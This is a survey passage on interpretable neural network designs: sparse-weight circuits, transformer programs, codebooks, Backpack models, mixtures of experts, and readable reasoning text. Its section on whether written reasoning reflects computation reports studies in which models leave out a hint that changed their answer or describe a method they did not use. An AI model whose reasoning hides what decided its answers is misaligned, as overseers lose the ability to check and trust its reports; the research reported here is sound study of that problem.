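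The researchers keep at least four weights for each neuron, since a neuron with no connections can't learn anything. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at most points in the model. The one dense part, where nearly all the weights are nonzero, is a table that adjusts the logit of every possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

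In a weight-sparse model, most connections between neurons are missing, whatever the input. Softmax linear units and mixtures of experts instead limit how much of a model is active at once, and leave the connections between neurons dense.

### Why few connections discourage superposition

Three features can share two channels of the residual stream by lying at 120 degrees to each other. If one lies along the first channel, a neuron can read it with a single weight. The other two each lie across both channels, so a neuron needs two weights to read either one properly. In an ordinary model, a feature may be spread over thousands of channels, so a neuron needs thousands of weights to read it.

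OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes sparse models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections. With so few connections, a neuron can't read a feature that is spread across many channels. Giving the feature its own channel uses the fewest weights, one to write it and one to read it. Researchers can also widen the model without adding nonzero weights, which makes more channels available.

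Superposition also produces meaningless connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer dense transformer and calculates how strongly each token pushes the model towards each possible next token. The strongest direct push from the token "IN" is towards "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection seems to be a side effect of fitting 4,096 tokens into 256 channels. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so it does little harm, but anyone reading the weights could mistake it for a rule. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post from the OpenAI side, the author describes the absence of such interference as the big advantage of sparse weights, and having to train a new model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute as a tolerable drawback.

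Sparse training reduces superposition but does not eliminate it. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to continue a loop with either "in" or a colon, depending on whether the loop began with "for" or "while". In another, it chooses whether the program should open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name. In a third, it chooses how to add to a variable, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

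For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone. They divided the model into nodes, such as single neurons and single channels in an attention head, and gave each node a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data. With the model's weights fixed, a training procedure then adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes switched on)

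where k sets the penalty for a larger circuit. The researchers wanted the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

They did the same with a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, measured by the number of edges (nonzero weights connecting two nodes in the circuit).

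Ablation tests showed that the small circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. The circuits could do the tasks with every other node held at its average value. When the researchers instead ablated only the circuit's nodes, task performance collapsed.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also picked three that looked simple and worked out by hand what each part did. This took about a day per circuit.

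### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. Given `print("hello`, the model has to choose a double mark. The model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

An MLP near the start of the model processes the token that opens the string. One of its neurons detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The last token's query is always roughly the same positive number, so the head attends to whichever earlier token has a large key.

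Here is how that works with invented numbers. Suppose the key is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at five other tokens, and the query is 2. Multiplying gives a score of 8 for the opening mark and 0 for the others. The softmax then gives the opening mark

e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + 5) ≈ 99.8%

of the attention. The head copies the type from there almost unchanged. A positive value raises the logit of the double mark, and a negative value raises the logit of the single mark.

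The researchers checked some of these simplifications on ordinary code as well as on the task. For example, fixing the query at a constant everywhere raised the model's loss by 0.000026, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The four main components have only 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so the researchers think someone could find this mechanism by following the connections without knowing the task in advance.

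At this level of detail, a person might well close a string the same way, by looking back for the opening quote mark, noting its type and repeating it.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to close a list. A flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` needs one closing bracket, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2, 3` needs two. The model's circuit takes an average, whereas a programmer would keep a count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket.

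The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few channels that act as bracket detectors. An attention head then reads these detectors, but its query is close to zero, so every token gets almost the same score. With n tokens, each gets 1/n of the attention. If the detector reads 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, the head writes

signal = number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens

The model uses this signal as the depth of the list. A head in a later layer turns it into a yes-or-no answer using an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the tokens' scores for attention. If the sink's score is 5 and there is only one token to attend to, that token gets about 5% of the attention when it scores 2 and about 95% when it scores 8. The signal sets the token's score, so the head writes almost nothing when the signal is weak and pushes the output towards two closing brackets when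 it is strong.

This method works only if the number of tokens doesn't vary too much. In the following example, also with invented numbers, the model closes two brackets if the signal is above 0.075:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Brackets the model closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two |
| Nested list with a longer row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
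| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list twice. Long nested lists made it close only one bracket, and this error varied with the strength of the depth signal. This happened in the complete model, not just the isolated circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be taking an average too, although the shared error doesn't prove it.

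A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a low task loss, because the researchers didn't select the circuit to fit that prediction. The circuit is also a clear example of a mechanism that people can read but wouldn't use themselves.

However, the short description leaves a lot out. The researchers checked that some parts were mostly redundant, then removed them by hand and strengthened others to compensate. The six channels in the final description have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The attention channels and neurons that the researchers left out have another 1,217. They doubt anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task.

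They explained the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, less completely. When the code contains `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name `current` into the `set()` token's stream. When `current` appears again later, another head attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it. Induction heads find their place in a repeated sequence in much the same way.

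### Bridges to dense models

Almost everyone uses dense models, so explanations of sparse models would be more useful if they also applied to dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two with bridges, which are pairs of simple maps that translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back.

The researchers took a trained dense model with four layers and trained a sparse model alongside it, placing a bridge before each attention and MLP sublayer. The bridges had to translate activations accurately between the two models in both directions. The researchers also ran hybrids, which start computing in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Training rewarded the hybrids for making the same predictions as the dense model. This pushes the sparse model to compute similar things at similar depths, since otherwise its later layers couldn't take over from the dense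 model.

In one test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and worked out how its activity would change if the mark were single. The bridge translated this difference into a change to the dense model's activations. When the researchers applied that change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

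Another test used a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes lines of Python that need a colon at the end, such as "while True", from lines that don't, such as "return True". Translating a change in this channel to the dense model made that model more likely to add a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker.

These two results show that a readable channel in one model can point to a direction that matters in another, but not that the dense model determines the type of mark by the same steps. The team calls the results preliminary. It also found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models that started from different random weights.

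### Circuits for a nonsense task

Pruning searches a huge number of possible circuits. A model with 10,000 nodes, for example, has about 10⁸⁷ circuits of 30 nodes. Some of them might do a task well even if the complete model does it differently or doesn't do it at all.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for such cases. He trained two-layer sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for choosing "he" or "she" after a name, and for a harder task with "him" and "her". For choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the main finding mostly held up. The circuits also looked interpretable.

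He then replaced the answers in the pronoun task with nonsense. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the right answer was now "when", and after the same sentence about Leo it was "is". No story continues like this, so training should not have taught the model the task. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

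This can happen when two nodes cancel each other out. Suppose that after male names, node A adds 3 to the logit for "is" and node B subtracts 3. Together they have no net effect in the full model. A circuit that keeps A and drops B will predict "is" after every male name, although the full model never does.

Nodes can also behave differently in the circuit than in the complete model. In one case, a node responded positively to male names in the complete model but negatively to female names in the circuit. In another, an attention head attended to the earlier name in the complete model but equally to every token in the circuit. The head still worked in the circuit, but only because pruning had kept values that respond to names and little else. That circuit therefore doesn't show how the complete model finds the name.

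Drori also tested whether circuits generalise like the models they come from. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", because it refers to Leo. A circuit can get this right by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Both rules give the same answer when the two names differ in gender. Drori pruned only on sentences of this kind, then tried others such as "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where both names are male and the second rule gives "her".

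The complete model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it must have been relying mainly on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 produced a circuit that was accurate enough to count. Many of these circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched. They had passed the ablation test because they did well on the sentences used for pruning.

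Part of the problem may come from the step that rescales the residual stream. If a node contributes 1 to a stream of size 20, its share after rescaling is 0.05. If pruning removes most of the other activity and the size falls to 4, the same node's share rises to 0.25. A few nodes can therefore do work that took many nodes in the complete model. When Drori kept the original scale during pruning, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so keeping the scale doesn't fully solve the problem.

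Drori says his results show a flaw in the pruning method and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. He also used a variant of the method, setting removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI's team held them at their average activation. He thinks averages might have been more faithful, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit has stronger support than the circuits he criticises, since it correctly predicted errors in the complete model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test that lets an irrelevant node take any value it has on other inputs, instead of only its average.

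One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having usually found the opposite. Another objected to earlier studies Drori cites, which used similar methods to find circuits that did well on vision tasks in networks with random weights. The commenter compared this to searching through random pieces of metal until one works as a screw, which wouldn't show that a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. The comparison relied on the lottery ticket hypothesis, that large random networks contain small networks that can be trained to do well. Drori replied that the circuits in those studies hadn't been trained, and the commenter accepted the correction.

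The most useful reply came from researchers who split a model's weights into simpler components. They had seen the same problem and proposed an adversarial test. Someone selects the nodes that supposedly matter, and an optimisation procedure then searches for the combination of other nodes that does the most damage when switched off. A circuit that depends on A without B would fail because the procedure would leave B on. The group's paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes using this kind of ablation on a language model with 67 million parameters. The ablation seemed important for identifying which parts mattered, and the group thinks this casts doubt on circuits found by most other methods.

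### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights across all the kinds of text a model was trained on, which avoids pruning the model for a chosen task.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote short computer programs that might describe them, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". The researchers then tested each description by switching the weight on only where the description applies:

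recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If the loss is 2.001 with the weight on only where the description applies, the description recovers 90% of the weight's effect. A description passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect and turning the weight on only in the remaining places recovers at most 25%. It also has to apply to no more than half of the text, because "any token" would otherwise pass.

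The researchers tested the descriptions on text that hadn't been used to write them:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed one test | Nonzero weights that passed reliably over ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

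The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, written for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the ranges from the more lenient test, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The gap is wider on the stricter test because most of the dense models' successes depended on which text the researchers happened to use. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share a design and training text.

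One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions suggest that some matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at the neuron would see a single "number detector".

Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description, even in the sparse models. The programs could check only a few neighbouring tokens, so they would miss a weight that depends on meaning or on something much earlier in the text. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what the model uses it to compute. For example, knowing that a weight matters at opening brackets wouldn't reveal that the model averages them.

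### Making a finished model sparse

Engineers can remove most of the weights from a finished model with little loss of accuracy, and this takes much less compute than training a sparse model from the start. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether it also gives smaller circuits, which would make readable models easy to get. He removed 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and trained the model further to recover some accuracy. He then looked for the nodes that determine whether an image is assigned to a particular class, such as American alligators.

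Zhang changed the pruning method in response to Drori's criticism. He required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, because a circuit trained on the correct labels might follow a rule that the model doesn't use. He also limited how much the rescaling step could amplify the remaining nodes, and compared only circuits that matched their models equally well.

The weights did fall more clearly into separate groups, but the circuits didn't shrink. Averaged over 100 classes, they took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the sparse ones. They contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. Circuits for different classes also overlapped at least as much as before. Without the limit on rescaling, the sparse models' circuits could look smaller, so a study that omitted it might have wrongly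 concluded that they had shrunk.

Another experiment provides evidence that the circuits matter for recognizing their classes. Removing 70% of the model's weights without further training cut its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the original alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all classes, restoring a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the damage to the model's confidence in the right answer, compared with at most 42% when the same number of weights were restored elsewhere.

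Zhang suggests that training a model with few weights can organise its computation around them, while removing weights after training leaves the existing organisation in place. This would explain why OpenAI's circuits were smaller and his weren't, but he didn't train a sparse image model to test it. The two studies also used different tasks. OpenAI's were choices between two tokens, which may need much less of a model than recognising an alligator.

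Sparse connections can also come from rewriting a finished model's weights instead of deleting them. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

This puts a new layer of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. Researchers can switch these units off one by one, as they would with neurons. Zhang's method keeps the original neurons, but this one creates new units, so it can separate functions that the original neurons mix.

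In models from GPT-2 up to Qwen3.5-27B, circuits made of these units generally needed fewer connections than circuits from other methods to reach the same accuracy. In most of the tests, the researchers replaced only one matrix. In GPT-2 they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, but then had to adjust the remaining weights to stop small errors from building up.

Yan and colleagues choose a circuit's units by estimating how much each contributes to the answer, not by searching for the combination with the lowest loss. Drori expected circuits chosen in a similar way to be more faithful than the ones he had studied, but thought someone should check whether they predict a model's behaviour on new prompts.

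## Models whose intermediate steps are programs, codes or written text

A sparse transformer has few connections, but the signals on them can take any value, and researchers still have to work out what the values mean. Other designs restrict the signals to discrete values, such as letters, counts or entries in a list. Reasoning models write some of their intermediate steps in words.

### A programming language for transformers

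Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A program receives the tokens of a text and their positions. It can change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. It can also move information between positions, as attention does, using two operations. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that satisfy a rule, and `aggregate` then averages, for each position, the values at the positions paired with it. A program can't repeat a step a number of times that depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

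Two lines are enough to count how often each letter occurs in a word:

`same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)`

`count = selector_width(same)`

The first line marks every pair of positions with the same letter, and the second counts the marks in each row. For "hello", the result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1:

| | h | e | l | l | o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **h** | ✓ | | | | | 1 |
| **e** | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
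| **l** | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| **l** | | | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| **o** | | | | | ✓ | 1 |

An attention head computes an average, so it can't count the marks directly. It can do so with the help of an MLP if the text begins with a start marker that every position also selects. At each "l", the head then selects three positions. If it reads 1 at the marker and 0 at the letters, the average is 1/3, and the MLP can compute

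count = 1 ÷ average − 1 = 2

The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model stops at the average, which is why long lists mislead it.

RASP describes what a transformer could compute, but a trained transformer may compute something else. Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer on a harder counting task. It reached 99.9% accuracy and attended to much the same positions as their program, but they had also rewarded it for copying the program's attention. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without training. Researchers can use these models to test interpretability tools because they already know the mechanism.

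### Transformers that convert to Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained a restricted transformer on examples and then converted it into a Python program that gives the same outputs.

The residual stream of such a model is a list of named variables. Each part of the model writes to its own variable, so features can't overlap. An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and its rule pairs each possible query with a single key. Some heads copy the value from the nearest matching position, while others count the matches. Each MLP is a lookup table, which has 64 rows if it reads two variables with eight possible values each.

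Training makes small changes, but a head can't switch gradually from one variable to another. Each head therefore starts with a mixture of variables, which training narrows until only one remains. Only the model's last step, which adds up scores for the possible answers, keeps ordinary weights.

On five of seven short tasks, such as reversing or sorting up to eight symbols, the best programs were more than 99% accurate, but they did worse on longer inputs. Friedman and colleagues also trained a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. It worked partly by favouring the label "location" after words such as "at" and "In".

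The code can differ from what a programmer would write. One sorting program has about 300 lines and uses many partial rules. For example, one attention head looks for a 1 when the model is filling early positions and for a 4 when it is filling later ones. If the head finds a 1, it makes 1 a more likely output in the first two positions. The rule is readable, but it resembles Llama's bag of heuristics for arithmetic more than the way a person sorts numbers.

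### Checking every input

Readable code can reveal errors that a test misses. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained a program to count how often each number appears in a list, and it got every answer in its test sample right. A logic solver then found a counterexample, a list of seven 4s. The code counts the seven matches correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at six because no training example had seven as an answer.

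The researchers retrained models with more large counts and checked them on every list of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, which makes

6 + 6² + 6³ + … + 6⁷ = 335,922

lists. All five retrained models got all of them right. Such complete checks are possible only for short inputs. On a harder counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours for inputs of eight.

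Longer programs are harder to understand even when every line is visible. Another of their programs ranks numbers by how often they occur. It has more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP parts. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returns 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to the scores for second place:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
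|---|---|---|
| The number of 4s in the list | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| **Total** | **7.31** | **14.35** |

The program correctly counts four 4s, but this count lowers the right answer's score far more than the wrong answer's. This explains one error on one list. Lee and colleagues could not reconstruct the program's whole method for ranking numbers.

Forcing the model's choices to be discrete can also damage what it has learned. At one point in training, a model that still used mixtures got 90.5% of its additions completely right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2% right.

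### Programs inside ordinary transformers

Researchers can sometimes extract a program from a transformer that they did not restrict in advance. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small, conventionally trained models in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if a simpler operation can replace the model's rescaling step, but the initial program lists every route that information can take through the layers. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a text, it has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers cut this program to three lines by removing parts while checking that it still agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs.

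Extraction succeeded only for models that generalised to longer inputs. The researchers trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks, they found models that could handle the longer inputs, and they extracted programs from these. For three other tasks, no model could handle the longer inputs, and extraction failed. Among simple artificial languages, extraction succeeded for nine of the 14 whose models generalised and for none of the three whose models didn't. A short program was therefore good evidence of a general mechanism, but some general mechanisms didn't reduce to a short program.

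One extracted program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It averages, as OpenAI's bracket circuit does, but it also uses the share of the text that the start marker takes up. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share shows how long the text is. The program's comparisons amount to computing

depth = (share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets) ÷ share of the start marker

After "(()", the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the depth is 1. After "()()(()", they are 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the depth is still 1. A model can therefore use averages to handle texts of different lengths, though a programmer probably wouldn't do it that way.

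Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could reduce a whole language model to a simple program, because its training text is too varied, but they think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks. For instance, induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, match a program the team extracted for copying text. Other researchers still prefer to restrict the architecture. *Weights to Code* (2026), for example, proposes a "Discrete Transformer" that yields executable programs and can also work with continuous quantities.

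### Codes in place of continuous activations

Instead of turning a whole model into a program, engineers can limit what its layers pass on. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added codebooks to trained transformers and trained them further. A codebook is a learned list of directions, called codes. When an activation arrives, the codebook finds the k codes closest to it in direction and passes on their sum:

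new activation = code 1 + code 2 + … + code k

Each code is either on or off, so a feature can't pass through at a strength too weak to notice, which Anthropic's researchers suspected was happening with softmax linear units. If only one of a codebook's 10,000 codes can be active, the codebook passes on at most about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000) per token.

Tamkin and colleagues tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 numbered states, each of which could lead to ten others. The model learned codes for single states, which identified those states with 97% precision on average, compared with 71% for the best matching neurons. When they swapped the active codes in the MLP layers for those of another state, the model's predictions changed almost entirely to those for the other state. The restriction also made the model worse at the task, as 64% of the moves it generated were valid,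 compared with 97% for the original model.

They also applied codebooks to language models of up to 410 million parameters and found codes for months, negative emotions and topics such as dragons. Switching on the dragon codes made a model write about dragons. A codebook shows which codes a layer passed on, but not how the attention and MLP parts between codebooks produced them. People also have to name the codes by looking at the texts that activate them. Gao and colleagues say in their survey of interpretable designs that it is still unclear how codebooks behave in larger models.

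Later models have used codebooks for other purposes. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that averages the activations of several neighbouring tokens into one "concept" and predicts the next concept as well as the next token. It divides each concept into segments, each with its own codebook. Four codebooks of 1,000 entries each, for example, could represent a trillion concepts, but someone interpreting the model would have to learn how the entries combine as well as what each one means. The model also predicts a weighted mixture of entries instead of choosing one, which makes its steps less discrete than Tamkin's.

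### Word senses that add up to a prediction

Backpack language models make the parts of a prediction readable by attaching them to words. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave every word 16 "sense vectors" that stay the same in every text. For "science", one sense favours next words such as "fiction" and "denial", another favours "replication" and "citation", and another favours "settled". The senses reflect different uses of the word rather than dictionary meanings.

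To predict the next word, the model adds up the senses of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight:

logit = sum of (weight of each sense × that sense's score for the next word)

Suppose the "fiction" sense of "science" has a score of 6 for the word "fiction". If the context gives this sense a weight of 0.5, it adds 3 to that word's logit, and if the weight is 0.1, it adds 0.6. The weights are never negative, so a sense that raises a word's logit in one text can't lower it in another.

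An edit to a sense therefore has the same kind of effect everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues edited "MacBook" to associate it with HP instead of Apple, and the model then wrote about HP's MacBook. They also found a sense that linked words such as "CEO" and "nurse" to a gender. Weakening that sense reduced the model's bias in a limited test.

The weights come from an ordinary transformer, which accounts for 124 million of the 170 million parameters in the largest model. Readers can see that the "fiction" sense of "science" had a large weight, but not why. Steerling, which is nearly 50 times as large, has the same limitation in its concept layer.

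### Many small experts

A mixture-of-experts model shows which of its experts process each token. Early versions had few experts per layer, so each expert handled many unrelated subjects. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) increased the number to 262,144 per layer. It stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and every pairing of a first half with a second half makes one expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144. The number of parameters therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

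Their largest model has 4.1 billion parameters. Many experts seem to have a narrow role, and the researchers could remove knowledge of a subject or a programming language by switching off groups of them. But the labels need checking, because an expert labelled "chemical compounds" responds strongly not only to parts of "HClO" and "SO2" but also to "Formula F2" in what looks like a text about nutrition. That expert might just respond to letters near numbers.

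*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) introduces MoE-X, which treats all the experts in a layer as one very wide MLP with few active neurons. In small models trained on chess games, neurons were easier to interpret when layers were wider and sparser. Researchers can compare each neuron's activity in these models with the actual board.

Most leading models whose designs are public use mixtures of experts to save computation. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether this also makes the models easier to interpret. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, they trained probes to identify a concept from only a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough in a mixture-of-experts model, while dense models usually needed several. The advantage was greatest in models that use the smallest share of their experts for each token. They describe the experts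 as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

The best neuron could come from any expert, so models with more experts had more chances of a good match. Comparing two OLMo models with similar total parameter counts makes it less likely that size explains the result.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that a single expert is the wrong thing to interpret. They found that individual experts respond to unrelated things, but a token's path through the experts of successive layers has a clearer meaning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes one kind of path in a Python type annotation, another when it introduces a list or statement, and a third in a time such as 10:30. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the English word "overseas" shares a path with Chinese words for the same idea.

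The two findings are compatible because an expert may contain a neuron that responds only to closing brackets in LaTeX while its other neurons have other functions. Paths are harder to list than experts, however. The paths in gpt-oss-20b ran through nine layers with 32 experts each, which allows 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, combinations. A path also shows only which experts processed a token, not what each expert computed.

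### Why long computations need text

Reasoning models produce the most readable steps because they write text before they answer. The main purpose of this text is to allow more computation. A transformer with 32 layers can perform only 32 layers of computation in sequence before it chooses a token. Lee and colleagues wrote an addition program by hand that passes carries from layer to layer. It needs n + 2 layers for numbers of n digits, so 32 layers could add numbers of up to 30 digits. Cleverer methods may need fewer layers, but Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass.

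Writing removes this limit because each new token is fed back into the bottom of the model and starts another pass. A hundred tokens allow up to 3,200 layers in sequence. Attention also lets later tokens use the activity at earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A computation with too many steps for one pass therefore has to go through the text, because the model can return a result from its top layer to its bottom layer only by writing a token.

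Millière and Rathkopf compare writing out intermediate steps to doing a sum with pen and paper instead of in one's head. They also cite evidence from inside models that several circuits use information from the written steps to form the answer. So the text is often part of the mechanism, though its content may still be incomplete or wrong.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually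 longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

The experiment shows that written reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer. Following a hint takes so few steps that a model can do it within one forward pass, without writing it down. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about problems too long for one pass, where the model has to write down some intermediate results. Even then, the model does not have to write down everything that influenced those results.

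Written reasoning also tends to sound human, because models learn to write from people. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, although it had used a different one.

Even if a model really follows the column method from one written line to the next, its mechanism may be human-like only in the order of those steps. Within a line, it could compute 6 + 9 = 15 by representing the numbers as points on several circles and combining them, and the text wouldn't show this.

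### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models can do extra computation without writing out the steps. Geiping and colleagues built a model in 2025 that can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Millière and Rathkopf report that its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions. They also tested it on a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favored the jars as the thing that was too big, but after more it favored the correct answer, the glow sticks.

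A reader of the output would see only the answer change. With written reasoning, the model must turn a result into a word before using it in another pass. Here the whole list of numbers goes back in, which keeps more information but removes the text people could check. Ordinary transformers may be moving in a similar direction, to a lesser extent, since Anthropic's newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

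*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model reasons in codes from a codebook. To make the codes readable, the researchers convert images of written reasoning into codes and train a decoder to recover the original text. After training, the decoder only translates the codes for people. If the translation is accurate, people can check a shorter form of the reasoning without making the model write it all out. But because the decoder learns from written reasoning, it could produce a plausible explanation that differs from how the model reached its answer.

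## What interpretable architectures cost in capability

Designs that make a model easier to read also restrict it, for example by removing connections, limiting signals to a list of codes or splitting predictions into named concepts. Many developers assume that any such restriction makes a model less capable, but other researchers argue that a well-designed readable model can do as well as an opaque one. The measured effects vary widely. One design needs up to 1,000 times the compute (the amount of arithmetic) of an ordinary model, while another seems to lose only a few points on benchmarks.

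### Many models that fit equally well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people often use opaque models without gaining anything from them. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mainly concerns tabular data, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each person and columns for age and criminal record. One example is a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts used.

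Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well. Suppose the best possible model is wrong in 30% of cases, and a court would accept 31%. Any model will then do if

error ≤ lowest possible error + 1 percentage point

The more models meet this condition, the more likely it is that at least one of them is readable. Statisticians call the models that meet it the Rashomon set. Madsen and colleagues cite later work that found these sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures.

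The argument is weaker for language models because they have to build their own features from tokens, whereas the columns of a spreadsheet already mean something to people. A readable model that predicts text just as well might exist but take a great deal of compute to find. This is roughly true of OpenAI's sparse transformers, some of which predict code as well as small dense models.

### The price of sparse weights

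Gao and colleagues at OpenAI estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. They measured capability by how well a model predicts code, and readability by the size of its circuits for simple tasks.

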